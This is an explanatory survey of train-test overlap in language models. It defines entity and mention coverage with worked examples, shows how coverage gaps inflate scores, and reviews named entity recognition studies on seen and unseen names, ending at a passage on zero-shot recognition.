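# Overlap between pre-training data and test data in language models, with entity coverage as a case

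## Overlap between pre-training and test data, and how entity coverage is counted

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word of a text, and by doing so repeatedly it can write text and answer questions. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, most of it from the web. Researchers then measure its abilities with a test set, a collection of questions or passages with the right answers. Because the web holds so much, part of a test set usually occurs in the training text too. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) defines this overlap as the extent to which the test data appears in the training data. Overlap matters because people use test scores to predict how well a model will do on new material of the same kind. A model that scores 84% on a test may do worse on new material if its training data included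 some of the test.

Overlap can be strong, as when the training text contains a test question word for word with its answer, or weak, as when it merely mentions a city that the test also mentions. Much of the research on weaker overlap concerns entities, which are particular things with names, such as people, places, organisations or diseases. Entity coverage is the share of the distinct entities in a test set that occur at least once in a given body of training text. Computing it requires the training text, which developers rarely release. Of the 30 models that Zhang and colleagues examined in 2024, four had open training data and five more came with published overlap statistics. Much of the evidence therefore comes from small or open models.

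### Training, testing and generalisation

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe pre-training as learning about language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens (words or pieces of words) in vast amounts of text. That text is the pre-training corpus. Public examples include C4, with 156 billion tokens of filtered English web pages, and Dolma, with three trillion tokens of web text, academic papers, code, books and other material. Developers often then train the model on a smaller set of chosen data, which is called fine-tuning. If that data consists of solved examples of one task, such as news sentences in which people have marked every name, it is a task training set.

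At each position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows. With base-2 logarithms, the error is one bit if that probability was 1/2 and ten bits if it was 1/1024. The average error over a text is the cross-entropy. Training reduces it, and researchers also use it as a test score, where lower is better.

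The usual score for questions with one right answer is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Tasks in which the model has to find things need two scores, precision and recall. Suppose an article contains 16 names, and a model marks 10 stretches of text as names, 8 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its markings that are correct, is 80%. Its recall, the share of the true names that it found, is 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is about 62% here.

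All these scores are meant to indicate how well a model generalises. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) roughly defines generalisation as carrying knowledge and strategies over from past experience to new experience. For decades, researchers made sure the test data was new by splitting one collection at random, training on one part and testing on the other. With web-scale training, nobody has made sure that the training and test data differ, because the test's designer no longer controls both. As Zhang and colleagues point out, model developers now choose the training text, which they often keep private, while other people write the tests and often publish them.

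A test score should estimate how well a model will perform on text from future use, such as next month's news stories or medical notes that nobody has written yet. That text will repeat many names from the pre-training corpus, because people keep writing about the same countries, companies and diseases. A good test should therefore contain familiar material in about the same proportion as future use will. It should not contain the answers unless they will also be available in future use.

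Whether a name is "seen" or "unseen" depends on which text is meant, since a name absent from the task training set may occur many times in the pre-training corpus. Hupkes and colleagues therefore treat possible data shifts between pre-training and test separately from those between task training and test. "Seen" means only that a string or entity is present in a text, and a model may have retained nothing from one passing mention.

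### Three strengths of overlap

Suppose a test question asks who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, and the answer is Virginia Woolf. A corpus can overlap with this item in three different ways.

Training data may contain a whole test item, for example on a quiz page that prints the question and the answer together. The presence of test items in the training data, exact or reworded, is called contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish exact duplicates, which repeat a test example verbatim apart from formatting, from semantic duplicates, which share its logical core in other words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A page with only the question reveals much less than a page that also gives the answer, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) finds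 this distinction throughout earlier work.

Pre-training data may also contain the fact that answers a test question without containing the question itself, as when a biography or library catalogue gives a book's title and author together. Jurafsky and Martin use this example, with a sentence ending in Woolf's name, to illustrate what a model can learn about the world from predicting the next word. Researchers cannot easily check millions of documents for a stated fact, so they count co-occurrences, which are documents or passages that mention both entities. This count is an imperfect stand-in, because a bookshop's stock list may mention the title and Woolf on the same page without connecting them, and a biography may state the fact while calling the author "she". Tests built from public documents tend to have this kind of overlap by design. The questions in SQuAD, a widely used reading test,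 are about Wikipedia passages, and Zhang and colleagues note that even its held-out examples depend on that public text.

Lastly, the corpus may contain only the name. For example, it might list Virginia Woolf among people who lived in Bloomsbury but never mention the book.

Overlap in names alone is extremely common because corpora are enormous and draw heavily on Wikipedia and the news, and people who write tests use the same sources and prefer things that readers have heard of. Overlap in single words can be almost complete. According to *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), about 99.99% of the vocabulary of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, occurs at least once in each of three web corpora. Coverage of names will be lower because they are rarer than ordinary words, but the reason for the overlap is the same. Longer strings are much less likely to appear. Vu, He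 and colleagues (2023), in *Koala*, a searchable index of pre-training corpora, looked up the test answer "plastic bags floating in the ocean" in a large web corpus. It contained "plastic bags" 39,722 times, "in the ocean" 44,233 times, and the complete phrase four times. A test item can therefore be nearly or wholly absent from a corpus even when its parts appear often.

Name overlap is also often harmless, since the name alone does not give the answer. The list of Bloomsbury residents does little more than make Woolf a slightly more likely guess for any question about an English author. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling overlap in general "contamination" partly because they do not consider it necessarily bad. An experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues also offers some support by analogy. They fine-tuned a model on the texts most similar to test items, excluding actual duplicates, and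 scores did not improve. However, their tests were reasoning problems, and similarity of topic differs from a shared name.

How much shared names help a model depends on the task. If the task is to mark the names in a sentence and say whether each belongs to a person, a place or an organisation, a model that has learned "Woolf" as a surname can get most of the answer without the rest of the sentence. *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* (2020) warns that a network can reach considerable scores on this task by memorising names, though it refers to names in the task training set rather than in pre-training data.

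### Entity coverage and mention coverage

A mention is one occurrence of an entity in a text, and the number of mentions can differ a good deal from the number of entities. Jurafsky and Martin print a short news passage about air fares that contains five mentions of organisations but names only four organisations, because United Airlines appears once in full and once as "United". Each exact string that names an entity is a surface form, and a program that compares strings will count this airline's two surface forms as two entities. The same program will also count every "JFK" as the same entity, although the name may refer to a president, an airport or any of a number of schools. The usual remedy is entity linking, which matches each mention to an entry in a knowledge base but introduces errors of its own.

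Suppose that someone has settled this and has a list of the distinct entities in the test set. Write m(e) for the number of times the test set mentions entity e, and n(e) for the number of times the corpus mentions it, which is the entity's frequency. Then:

entity coverage = (number of test entities with n(e) ≥ 1) ÷ (number of test entities)

mention coverage = (sum of m(e) over the test entities with n(e) ≥ 1) ÷ (sum of m(e) over all test entities)

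Mention coverage is the share of test-set mentions whose entity occurs at least once in the corpus. Like entity coverage, it has a denominator taken from the test set, and neither ratio includes the size of the corpus. Entity coverage counts each entity in the test set once, while mention coverage counts it once per mention.

Consider a test set with 100 distinct entities and 200 mentions. The corpus contains 60 of the entities, and these account for 160 of the mentions. Entity coverage is 60/100, or 60%. Mention coverage is 160/200, or 80%. The gap comes entirely from repetition, as one can see by writing the one ratio in terms of the other:

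mention coverage = entity coverage × (average mentions per seen entity ÷ average mentions per entity)

The 60 seen entities have 160 mentions, or about 2.67 each, while the average across all entities in the test is 2. The seen entities therefore make up 60% of entities but 80% of mentions (60% × 2.67 ÷ 2).

Mention coverage could have been very different with the same entity coverage. If every entity is mentioned at least once, the 40 unseen entities account for between 40 and 140 of the 200 mentions, so mention coverage can be anywhere from 30% to 80%. It is 80% in the example because each unseen entity appears just once. It might be close to 30% in a test set of news stories about a politician who became known after the developers had collected the corpus.

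In practice, mention coverage is likely to be higher than coverage by distinct entity, because the names a test repeats are often common in other text too. Entity frequencies are very uneven. In the 3.6-billion-token corpus of *LMEnt* (2025), a suite of tools for tracing a model's knowledge to its pre-training data, about 13,000 entities have more than 1,000 hyperlinks each, while about 3.2 million have between one and ten. When a few items make up much of a text, the share of distinct items differs from the share of occurrences, and either can be higher. For example, Jurafsky and Martin report that in a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text, 86% of the distinct words have only one possible part of speech, but those words make up just 45% of the running text.

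The right coverage figure depends on how the score reported with it is calculated. Mention coverage suits a score in which each mention counts once, while entity coverage suits one that is calculated for each entity and then averaged over entities. The two figures are the same if each question has one entity and no entity appears twice.

Both ratios also count an entity that the corpus mentions once the same as one it mentions a million times. For short word sequences, *Koala* addresses this by computing the ratio at several thresholds, counting a sequence as covered only if it occurs at least 10 times, or 100, and so on into the millions. The formulas above can also use a higher threshold in place of n(e) ≥ 1. Work on named entity recognition, the task of marking names, also uses a version of the coverage ratio that accounts for whether an entity has the same label in the training set as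 in the test set.

### From coverage to an inflated score

To continue the example, suppose that the model handles 90% of the seen mentions correctly and 60% of the unseen ones.

| Entities | Distinct entities | Mentions | Correct mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in the corpus | 60 | 160 | 144 |
| Unseen in the corpus | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 200 | 168 |

The test reports 168 out of 200, or 84%. The same figure follows from mention coverage c and the two accuracies:

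accuracy = c × (accuracy on seen mentions) + (1 − c) × (accuracy on unseen mentions)

which here is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. (Anyone who put entity coverage in place of c would get 78%, the average over entities rather than over mentions, if accuracy within each group does not depend on how often an entity appears.) Now let somebody use the model on documents with more obscure names, where mention coverage is only 40%. Accuracy there is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72. The model has not changed, and neither has its skill with either sort of name, yet the test has promised 84% and the user gets 72%.

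The 12 points are the difference in coverage between the test and the use, multiplied by the difference in accuracy between seen and unseen mentions: (0.8 − 0.4) × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.12. If either difference is zero, there is no inflation, however high the test's coverage. The test can also underestimate accuracy, as it would for a use with 90% mention coverage, where the model would reach 87%.

This calculation assumes that the 90% and 60% figures hold outside the test, which they may not. Unseen names in specialist documents could be harder than those in the test, for example because they are longer or look like ordinary words. The gap between 90% and 60% also does not by itself prove that exposure in pre-training made the difference, because features like these might make rare names harder even for a model that had read none of the names in the test.

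Like accuracy, overall recall is the average of the scores on seen and unseen mentions, weighted by mention coverage, because every true mention is either seen or unseen. F1 does not split this way, because it also depends on precision, whose denominator is the number of markings the model made. Suppose a test has 200 true mentions, of which 160 are seen. The model makes 160 markings of seen names and 144 are correct, so precision, recall and F1 on seen names are each 90%. It makes 80 markings of unseen names and 24 are correct, which gives a recall of 60%, a precision of 30% and an F1 of 40%. Weighting the two F1 scores by mention coverage gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%, but the F1 for the whole test, with 168 of 240 markings correct, is about 76%. A reader who knows only the coverage of a new use and the two F1 scores therefore cannot work out what F1 to expect there, and has to ask for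 recall or the underlying counts.

### Two claims about inflation

People who call a test score inflated may mean either of two things. One is that the test contains more familiar names than real use does, so the score is too high as a forecast, as in the example of 84% and 72%. The other is that the model recalled an answer that the test's designers wanted it to work out, so the score measures the wrong ability, however well it predicts performance in real use. Hupkes and colleagues draw a similar distinction between motives for studying generalisation, though they do not apply it to inflated scores. A practical motive is to learn in what settings a model will work well, and an intrinsic one is to learn whether it has mastered the task in the way the task's designers intended. In their terms, the claim about familiar names is practical and the claim about recall is intrinsic.

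Familiar names can raise a model's test score even when the model could not have memorized the answers. For example, a reading test might use news articles published after the developers collected the corpus and ask which of two companies bought the other. The corpus cannot contain the answers, but it may contain information about what the companies make and who runs them. That information may make the articles easier for the model to interpret, so it may do better on familiar companies than on unfamiliar ones. If the test covers mostly famous companies and a user's documents cover mostly small ones, the score will overstate the model's accuracy on those documents, even though the model worked out every test answer from the article.

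Suppose the test and the use both have a mention coverage of 80%, so the weights agree and the forecast may be good. The model could still be ignoring the passages and answering from memory, because they concern well-known people it has read about. Somebody would notice only when a passage differed from the corpus and the model gave the old answer. Whether such recall is a defect depends on the purpose of the test. A quiz question about the author of *A Room of One's Own* is meant to test recall, and a model that had never met the fact could at best guess. But if the test is meant to measure reading, recall makes the score less accurate.

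Researchers can use a coverage figure to correct for unrepresentative names if they know the coverage of the intended use and have separate scores for seen and unseen mentions, which they then reweight to match that use. Reweighting cannot show whether the model recalled its answers. To find that out, researchers have to change the test itself, for instance by name replacement, which swaps the original names for others and leaves the structure of the problem alone. If the score then falls, the model may have lost an answer it remembered, or it may just read less well when the names are unfamiliar.

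## Named entity recognition: scores on names seen and unseen in training

In named entity recognition, a system has to find the names in a text and label each with its type. In "Chelsea bought a striker from Lens", Chelsea and Lens are football clubs, so the system should label both as organisations. In other sentences, Chelsea may be a district of London or somebody's first name. Developers usually test a system on text that people have labelled under the same rules as its task training set.

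Entity overlap is easy to measure in this task because people have already marked the names and the task training set is small enough to search completely. Researchers also had good reason to measure it early, since a system can label many test names just by remembering them from training. Most early systems had no pre-training, so researchers looked for overlap with the task training set.

CLiPS's *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, the web page for the CoNLL-2003 contest, traces the task to the Sixth Message Understanding Conference of 1995, where several systems performed well on English text. In 1997, Palmer and Day's *A Statistical Profile of the Named Entity Task* proposed a way to estimate a lower bound for scores from the statistics of a text collection. CoNLL-2003 produced a set of labelled Reuters news stories that became one of the most popular tests of the task.

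### Seen and unseen names in seven collections

*Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva, 2017) compares three systems on seven collections of news, broadcasts, telephone calls, web text and tweets. Two of the systems, Stanford NER and CRFSuite, learn from features such as a word's capitalisation, its first and last letters, and the words around it. The third, SENNA, is a neural network that represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) learned beforehand from unlabelled text.

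A test name counted as unseen if its surface form did not occur in the training data. Unseen names made up 35% of the names in the CoNLL-2003 development set, 50% in its final test set and 93% in a small collection of tweets. These are shares of mentions, so mention coverage ranged from 65% down to 7%. Some of that range reflects the size of the training sets, which have about 20,000 names for CoNLL and 321 for the tweet collection.

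Averaged over 19 test sets, F1 on seen names exceeded F1 on unseen names by 21.8 points for SENNA, 29.4 for CRFSuite and 35.7 for Stanford NER. Most of the difference was in recall. CRFSuite, for example, found 67% of seen names on average and 37% of unseen ones. SENNA's average is less certain than the other two because its printed scores for the OntoNotes and MSM test sets appear to be in the wrong rows, and some repeat Stanford NER's.

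Augenstein and colleagues also tried a method that only memorises, giving each string the label it had most often in training. Its average F1 was only 26, but its score on a collection predicted well how the actual NER systems would score on it.

A name's presence in the training set does not always help. Systems trained on OntoNotes news and tested on the final CoNLL set had an average F1 of about 55 on seen names and 60 on unseen ones. The researchers suspect that the regular contexts of CoNLL names helped, since the collection contains many cricket reports in which players' names occur in similar positions. The two collections also follow different labelling rules, so what a system learned about a name from one could be wrong in the other.

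### SENNA and the Reuters collection

SENNA's developers trained its word vectors for seven weeks on English Wikipedia, parts of the *Wall Street Journal* and Reuters RCV1, a large archive of news stories. The CoNLL-2003 stories come from the same archive, which is why the developers chose it, according to Augenstein and colleagues. The pre-training text therefore probably included the test articles, though without the labels.

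On the final CoNLL test, SENNA scored 93.0 on seen names and 89.5 on unseen ones, a gap of 3.5 points. Stanford NER scored 95.1 and 82.7, a gap of 12.4. (Both SENNA scores are higher than its overall F1 of 86.4 because they don't count cases where the system marked a name that wasn't there.) If the Reuters text helped, SENNA's lead over Stanford NER on unseen names should be larger here than on a test from another source. It was only slightly larger, at about seven points here and about four on MUC-7, an older news test that does not come from the Reuters archive.

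Such a small difference is weak evidence that the Reuters text helped, and it could have other causes. SENNA also uses lists of names, which may suit one test better than the other, and MUC-7's training set has only 552 names, far fewer than CoNLL's. Tuning to CoNLL is a weaker explanation, because Stanford NER's features had been tuned to it as well. Augenstein and colleagues used SENNA's vectors as distributed. To settle the matter, they would have needed a version trained without the Reuters archive.

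SENNA's developers did this within the task's rules. According to CLiPS, the contest's organisers supplied unlabelled text and lists of names and challenged entrants to find a way to use them.

### Exact, partial and new mentions

The systems in that comparison dated from 2011 or earlier. In *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020) repeated the comparison with newer language models, including BERT, which Google researchers had pre-trained on books and English Wikipedia. They also divided the names more finely. A test mention is an exact match if the training set contains the same string, including capitalization, with the same label. It is a partial match if at least one of its words, other than words like "of", occurs in a training name with that label. For example, "Hillary Clinton" is a partial match if the training set contains "Bill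 Clinton" as a person. All other mentions are new.

By this count, 52% of the mentions in the CoNLL-2003 test set are exact repeats, 20% are partial matches and 28% are new. Exact repeats make up 82% of mentions of places but only 14% of mentions of people, presumably because news stories keep returning to the same countries while the people in them change.

Taillé and colleagues fed BERT's representation of each word into a smaller network, which they trained on the labelled names. The table gives the F1 scores, with each group's share of test mentions in brackets. OntoNotes is a larger and more varied collection, and WNUT is a social media test set whose designers excluded exact repeats.

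| Test set | Exact match | Partial match | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 95.7 (52%) | 88.8 (20%) | 82.2 (28%) | 90.5 |
| OntoNotes | 96.9 (69%) | 88.6 (20%) | 81.1 (11%) | 93.5 |
| WNUT | none | 77.0 (12%) | 53.9 (88%) | 57.0 |

The first two rows are a real case of a score that rises with overlap. BERT scores three points higher on OntoNotes than on CoNLL, although its scores within each group are nearly the same. If OntoNotes had CoNLL's proportions of exact, partial and new mentions, its overall score would be about 90.8. Nearly the whole difference therefore comes from the larger share of repeated names. (F1 scores do not generally average in this way, but weighting the groups by their shares reproduces the overall scores in these two rows.)

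Taillé and colleagues consider even CoNLL's overlap unrealistically high. A company that pays for labelled text will want to run the trained system on far more text than it labelled, and most of that text will resemble the training set less than a test set drawn from the same source does.

### The entity coverage ratio

A name that has one label in training and another in the test can mislead a system that remembers it. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models*, proposed a measure that takes this into account, the entity coverage ratio. For a name e, and adding over every label k:

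ρ(e) = Σ [ (share of e's training mentions with label k) × (number of e's test mentions with label k) ] ÷ (number of e's test mentions)

The ratio is 0 if the name never occurs in the training set. In the paper's example, the training set labels "chelsea" as a person six times and as an organisation four times, while the test set labels it as a person three times and as an organisation twice. The ratio is (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) ÷ 5 = 0.52. (The paper prints 3 as the divisor, which would give 0.87, but there are five test mentions and only 5 gives the paper's answer.) One can read 0.52 as the share of test mentions that somebody would get right, on average, by picking labels at random in the training proportions.

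The figure for the whole test set is the average of the names' ratios, weighted by each name's share of the test mentions. It equals mention coverage if every seen name has the same single label in the training and test sets, and is lower otherwise.

Fu and colleagues used the ratio to sort the CoNLL test names into groups and scored several systems on each. The systems differed in how they represented words. Some began with random vectors, which carry no information until training on the labelled names adjusts them. Others used GloVe, a set of vectors computed from a large amount of web text, or FLAIR, a language model pre-trained on text one character at a time. These are some of the F1 scores:

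| Word representation | Ratio of 1 | Seen only under another label | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word vectors | 95.1 | 38.0 | 66.4 |
| Characters only, no pre-training | 79.9 | 69.7 | 77.6 |
| GloVe | 98.4 | 57.8 | 87.2 |
| FLAIR with GloVe | 98.6 | 73.6 | 93.4 |

The gap between fully covered and unseen names shrinks from about 29 points with random vectors to about 5 with FLAIR and GloVe together. Names that occur in training only under another label are the hardest for every system, even harder than unseen names. Some of this difficulty comes from labeling mistakes in the data. Fu and colleagues used low coverage ratios to find wrong labels and corrected 65 test sentences and 14 training sentences, after which the best system's overall score rose from 93.0 to 93.8.

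They also trained a system on each of seven collections and tested each system on all seven. Coverage of names predicted the scores fairly well, with exceptions. For a test set of web text, WNUT and CoNLL covered the names better than a set of magazine articles did, yet the system trained on the magazine articles scored higher. Its training names occurred in contexts much more like those in the test set, a similarity that a coverage ratio does not measure.

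### Two different scores for BERT

Fu and colleagues report 92.4 for BERT on unseen CoNLL names, while Taillé and colleagues report 82.2 on new ones. The two systems' overall scores are close, at 91.3 and 90.5, so the gap is not simply due to one system being much better than the other.

Fu's unseen names include partial matches such as "Hillary Clinton", which are easier to recognise than wholly new names. They exclude names seen only under another label, which are harder and can appear in Taillé's new group. Both differences favour Fu's higher score, but they are probably too small to explain the ten-point gap. Pooling Taillé's partial and new mentions gives a score of only about 85, and removing names seen only under another label would raise it to 92 only if they made up about half of the pool.

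The rest may come from how the two studies treat false markings. Taillé's scores for the separate groups of names average out to the overall score, as shown above. Fu's overall score for BERT is lower than its scores on both fully covered and unseen names, which suggests that some of the system's errors do not count against any group. If so, Fu's figures can be compared with one another but not with Taillé's.

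### Generalisation or pre-training coverage

Pre-training helps with names that are absent from the task training set. In Fu's table, replacing random vectors with GloVe adds 21 points on unseen names and about three on fully covered ones. The gap could have narrowed because the system became better at recognising unfamiliar names, or because many of these names had appeared in the pre-training data.

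With GloVe, the second explanation has to be at least partly right, because GloVe gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Suppose the training set labels Lahore as a place, and the test set mentions Karachi, which is not in the training set. Web pages use the two names in similar contexts, so their vectors are similar, and a system that has learned to label Lahore as a place will tend to label Karachi the same way. This only works if Karachi occurred often enough in the web text to have a vector.

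Taillé and colleagues found that GloVe's vocabulary lacks about 5% of the words in CoNLL test mentions, 3% in OntoNotes and 20% in WNUT. These figures measure pre-training coverage of single words, not whole names. CoNLL names average about one and a half words, so if the 5% counts every occurrence of a word, at most 7 or 8% of mentions contain a missing word. Since 28% of mentions are new relative to the training set, at least roughly 70% of those new mentions consist entirely of words GloVe had from pre-training. The lower coverage of WNUT also helps explain why systems using GloVe do badly there. The system that used GloVe alone scored 28 on new mentions, against BERT's 54.

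BERT, FLAIR and a similar model called ELMo build their representations from characters or pieces of words, so they can handle a name that did not appear in their pre-training text. They may recognise it from its spelling or from its context, such as a preceding "the mayor of". Taillé and colleagues tested how much context helps by comparing the full ELMo model with its first layer, which represents each word without using its neighbours. Adding the other layers raised F1 on new OntoNotes mentions from 75.5 to 79.9. Both versions had the same pre-training text, so the gain cannot come from exposure to more names. It most likely comes from better use of context, but the added layers could also store more information from the text about particular names.

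A small gap between scores on seen and unseen names is not by itself evidence of pre-training coverage. In the second row of Fu's table, the network that uses only characters has a gap of just two points, though it had no pre-training. It stores little about specific words, so its score depends little on whether a name appeared in training. It scores lower than the GloVe system on both groups.

A statistic computed only from the training and test sets cannot distinguish between the explanations. The share of new mentions in CoNLL is 28% whether a system uses random vectors or was pre-trained on the whole web, because the count does not use pre-training text. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to look up each new name in the pre-training corpus and compare scores on the names that occur there with scores on those that do not. Even then, the rarer names might be harder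 for other reasons.

*Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022) tested more than 20 models on news from 2020 labelled in the CoNLL style. Models did better when their pre-training text was closer in date to the test data. Later pre-training text would contain more of the names in the 2020 news, but it would also contain more recent vocabulary and phrasing, and the paper leaves separating these causes to future research.

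### Random splits and a way to avoid shared names

Many of the repeated names result from how researchers divide a collection. They usually assign documents at random, for example 80% to training and 10% each to development and testing, so two articles about the same event often end up in different sets. Babl, Hennen and colleagues (2025), in *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation*, examined seven widely used collections and found many shared names in all of them. They call a test name contaminated if the training set contains the same string with the same label. This is a much weaker kind of overlap than the presence of whole test items in the training data.

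In their main experiment, Babl and colleagues varied the overlap between training and test names. For each of five collections, they built training sets in which between 0% and 100% of the samples shared a name with the test set, keeping the number of samples and the test set the same. They trained three recent systems on these sets, producing 825 models. The share of overlapping samples correlated at 0.52 with F1 on seen names but only at 0.18 with F1 on unseen names. This is better evidence than a comparison of seen and unseen names within one test, where the unseen names may simply be harder. However, Babl and colleagues acknowledge that samples sharing names with the test set also tend to contain more names, so the training sets with more overlap also had more labelled names.

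To measure how far an ordinary score overstates performance on unseen names, researchers have recalculated F1 using recall on the unseen names alone. Precision is harder to divide between seen and unseen names. In their example, a system meant to find people marks Alice, Bob and Charlie in "Alice and Bob meet at Checkpoint Charlie", and only Alice had occurred in training. Its ordinary precision is 2/3, because Charlie is part of a place name. If only unseen names counted as correct, Alice would become an error and precision would fall to 1/3. Leaving Alice out altogether gives a fairer figure of 1/2, but researchers must first filter the system's output.

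Babl and colleagues keep the ordinary precision because it is simpler, which makes their estimate of the overstatement conservative. In the example, recall is 100% for all names and for unseen names, so with the precision of 2/3, F1 is 80% for both and there appears to be no overstatement. With the precision of 1/2, F1 on unseen names is about 67%, and the overstatement is 13 points.

Even by the cautious method, F1 on unseen names was lower for every system Babl and colleagues tested on the original splits. The difference ranged from 1.6 points on SciERC, which contains scientific abstracts, to 14.9 on a collection of *New York Times* articles. The paper's abstract gives a range of 2% to 10%. On the newspaper articles, one system's recall fell from 94% overall to 69% on unseen names. More overlap did not always mean a larger difference. Babl and colleagues put the contamination rate at 83%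 for CoNLL04, another news collection, and 70% for ACE05, but the difference was two to three points on CoNLL04 and six to nine on ACE05.

They also propose a way to divide a collection so that the parts share few names. The method represents the documents as a network in which the link between two documents is weighted by the number of names they share. A standard program then divides the network into parts of the required sizes, keeping the total weight of the links between parts as low as possible. For example, suppose articles A and B share five names, C and D share four, and B and C share one. Putting A and B in one part and C and D in the other cuts only the link of weight 1, while pairing A with C and B with D cuts all three links, for a total weight of 10. On real data, the method left no names shared between parts in at least four of the seven collections and reduced the number of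 shared names in the rest.

A test built this way is good for measuring performance on names that the training set lacks. It is less good for predicting performance in real use, which will include some familiar names, because the test includes none. The method may also make the test harder in other ways, since documents that share names tend to share a subject, and keeping them together will often leave the training and test sets with different subjects.

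The names in such a test are new only relative to the task training set. All three of Babl's systems start from language models whose pre-training text may contain any of these names, even if the labelled examples do not. The problem is greater for large language models, which the study does not cover. In *Padārtha* (2026), a test on classical Sanskrit, Google's Gemini found 56% to 67% of the names absent from the benchmark's training data, a much higher share than systems trained on that data found. It is unknown how many of those names were in Gemini's pre-training data.

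### Synonyms and new concepts in medical text

All the studies so far compare strings, so they count a new name for a familiar thing as unseen. This is especially a problem in medicine, where Motrin and ibuprofen are the same drug and companies regularly replace a code such as STI-571 with a brand name such as Gleevec. Medical datasets often link entities to a database of concepts, which makes it possible to tell a new name from a new thing.

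Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, sorted test mentions into three groups by whether their strings and concepts appear in the training set. Memorisable mentions repeat a training string. Synonyms are new strings for a concept in the training set. The third group contains new strings for new concepts. In NCBI-Disease, a collection of disease names from research abstracts, 65% of test mentions are memorisable, 24% are synonyms and 10% are new concepts. In BC5CDR, which covers diseases and chemicals, 62% of disease mentions and 64% of chemical mentions are memorisable. Matching text against a list of the training names, with no learning, finds 61% of the disease mentions in BC5CDR.

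Kim and Kang compared BERT with BioBERT, a version of BERT further pre-trained on PubMed, a database of medical research. They report only recall for the three groups, because a false positive doesn't belong to any of them.

| Test set | Model | Memorisable | Synonym | New concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | BERT | 95.0 | 79.0 | 70.7 |
| NCBI-Disease | BioBERT | 95.5 | 80.9 | 84.1 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | BERT | 91.5 | 64.0 | 63.4 |
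| BC5CDR, diseases | BioBERT | 93.3 | 74.9 | 73.7 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | BERT | 97.0 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | BioBERT | 97.8 | 82.1 | 87.0 |

The extra pre-training barely changes scores on memorisable names and usually raises scores on the others by six to thirteen points. The two models differ only in their pre-training, so the medical text must be the cause. Kim and Kang treat the gain as better generalisation. But PubMed contains many disease and drug names, and the test abstracts come from PubMed, so BioBERT's pre-training may have included them, much as SENNA's probably included the Reuters test stories. A concept absent from the training set may therefore have appeared often in BioBERT's pre-training text.

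COVID-19 is a useful exception because BioBERT was released before the disease existed. Kim and Kang collected 5,000 sentences from PubMed that mention it. BioBERT found 46% of the mentions after training on NCBI-Disease and 3% after training on the BC5CDR diseases. When they shortened the name to "COVID" in the same sentences, it found 86% and 55%, respectively. "COVID" was also almost certainly missing from all of BioBERT's training text, so the model can recognise a disease name that was not in that text, provided that it looks like the name of a disease. Letters followed by a number are more typical of chemical names, and BC5CDR contains many chemical names of that form. NCBI-Disease has one disease name with a similar form, "EA-2". Changing it to "EA" in the training set cut BioBERT's recall on COVID-19 from 46% to 11%.

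Concept links also allow partial credit. For each correct concept that was absent from training, *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) measures how close the system's predictions are to it in a hierarchy of medical concepts. A system that predicts a closely related disease scores higher than one that predicts a distant concept, though both would count as failures under plain recall.

*What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (Leaman, Islamaj and Lu, 2026) compared the training and test parts of nine medical and biological collections at four levels: all words, words within names, whole names and concepts. The collections rank differently by string overlap than by concept overlap. CellLink, which covers names for cell types, has a string overlap of only 9.1% but a concept overlap of 40.6%, the highest of any collection with concept links. Its texts refer to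 familiar cells with new combinations of familiar words, such as "resting CD4 memory T cells". Much of the test's difficulty therefore comes from unfamiliar names for familiar cell types, but a researcher who looked only at string overlap would think that most of the cell types were unfamiliar.

Leaman and colleagues report these percentages as Jaccard overlap, not coverage. Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct items found in both parts divided by the number found in either. If a test set has 100 concepts and all of them are among the 500 in the training set, coverage is 100% but Jaccard overlap is 20%. A large training set thus lowers the figure even when the test set contains nothing new.

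The conclusion about NCBI-Disease depends on how overlap is counted. Its concept overlap is 19.6%, from which Leaman and colleagues infer that it tests whether systems can handle new concepts. Yet Kim and Kang count about 90% of its test mentions as repeating either a string or a concept from the training set. The two figures are compatible because the first counts distinct concepts in both parts of the collection and the second counts test mentions. Kim and Kang's figure is the relevant one for predicting a score in which each mention counts once, and by that figure new concepts have little influence on the score.

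## Named entity recognition by language models given no training set

The taggers in the previous section all learned from labelled sentences, but a large language model can attempt the same task without any. A user gives it a text, lists the kinds of name to look for, such as people or medicines, and asks it to mark them. Researchers call this zero-shot recognition. Overlap can still occur without a training set for the task, because the test names may appear in the model's pre-training corpus. Developers of many zero-shot systems also fine-tune them on large collections of labelled names from other sources, which may include the test names too.

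### What "zero-shot" promises

"Zero-shot" recognition has at least two definitions. Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *FAMILIARITY*, define it as finding names of a given type, such as medicines, without any training examples. *Selecting and Merging* (2025) requires only that the model has had no labelled data from the target domain, such as music or politics. A model tuned on news stories in which every person's name is marked, then tested on people's names in articles about music, meets the second definition but not the first. Neither definition limits which names the model may have seen before, so a model could count as zero-shot even if every test name appeared thousands of times in its pre-training data.

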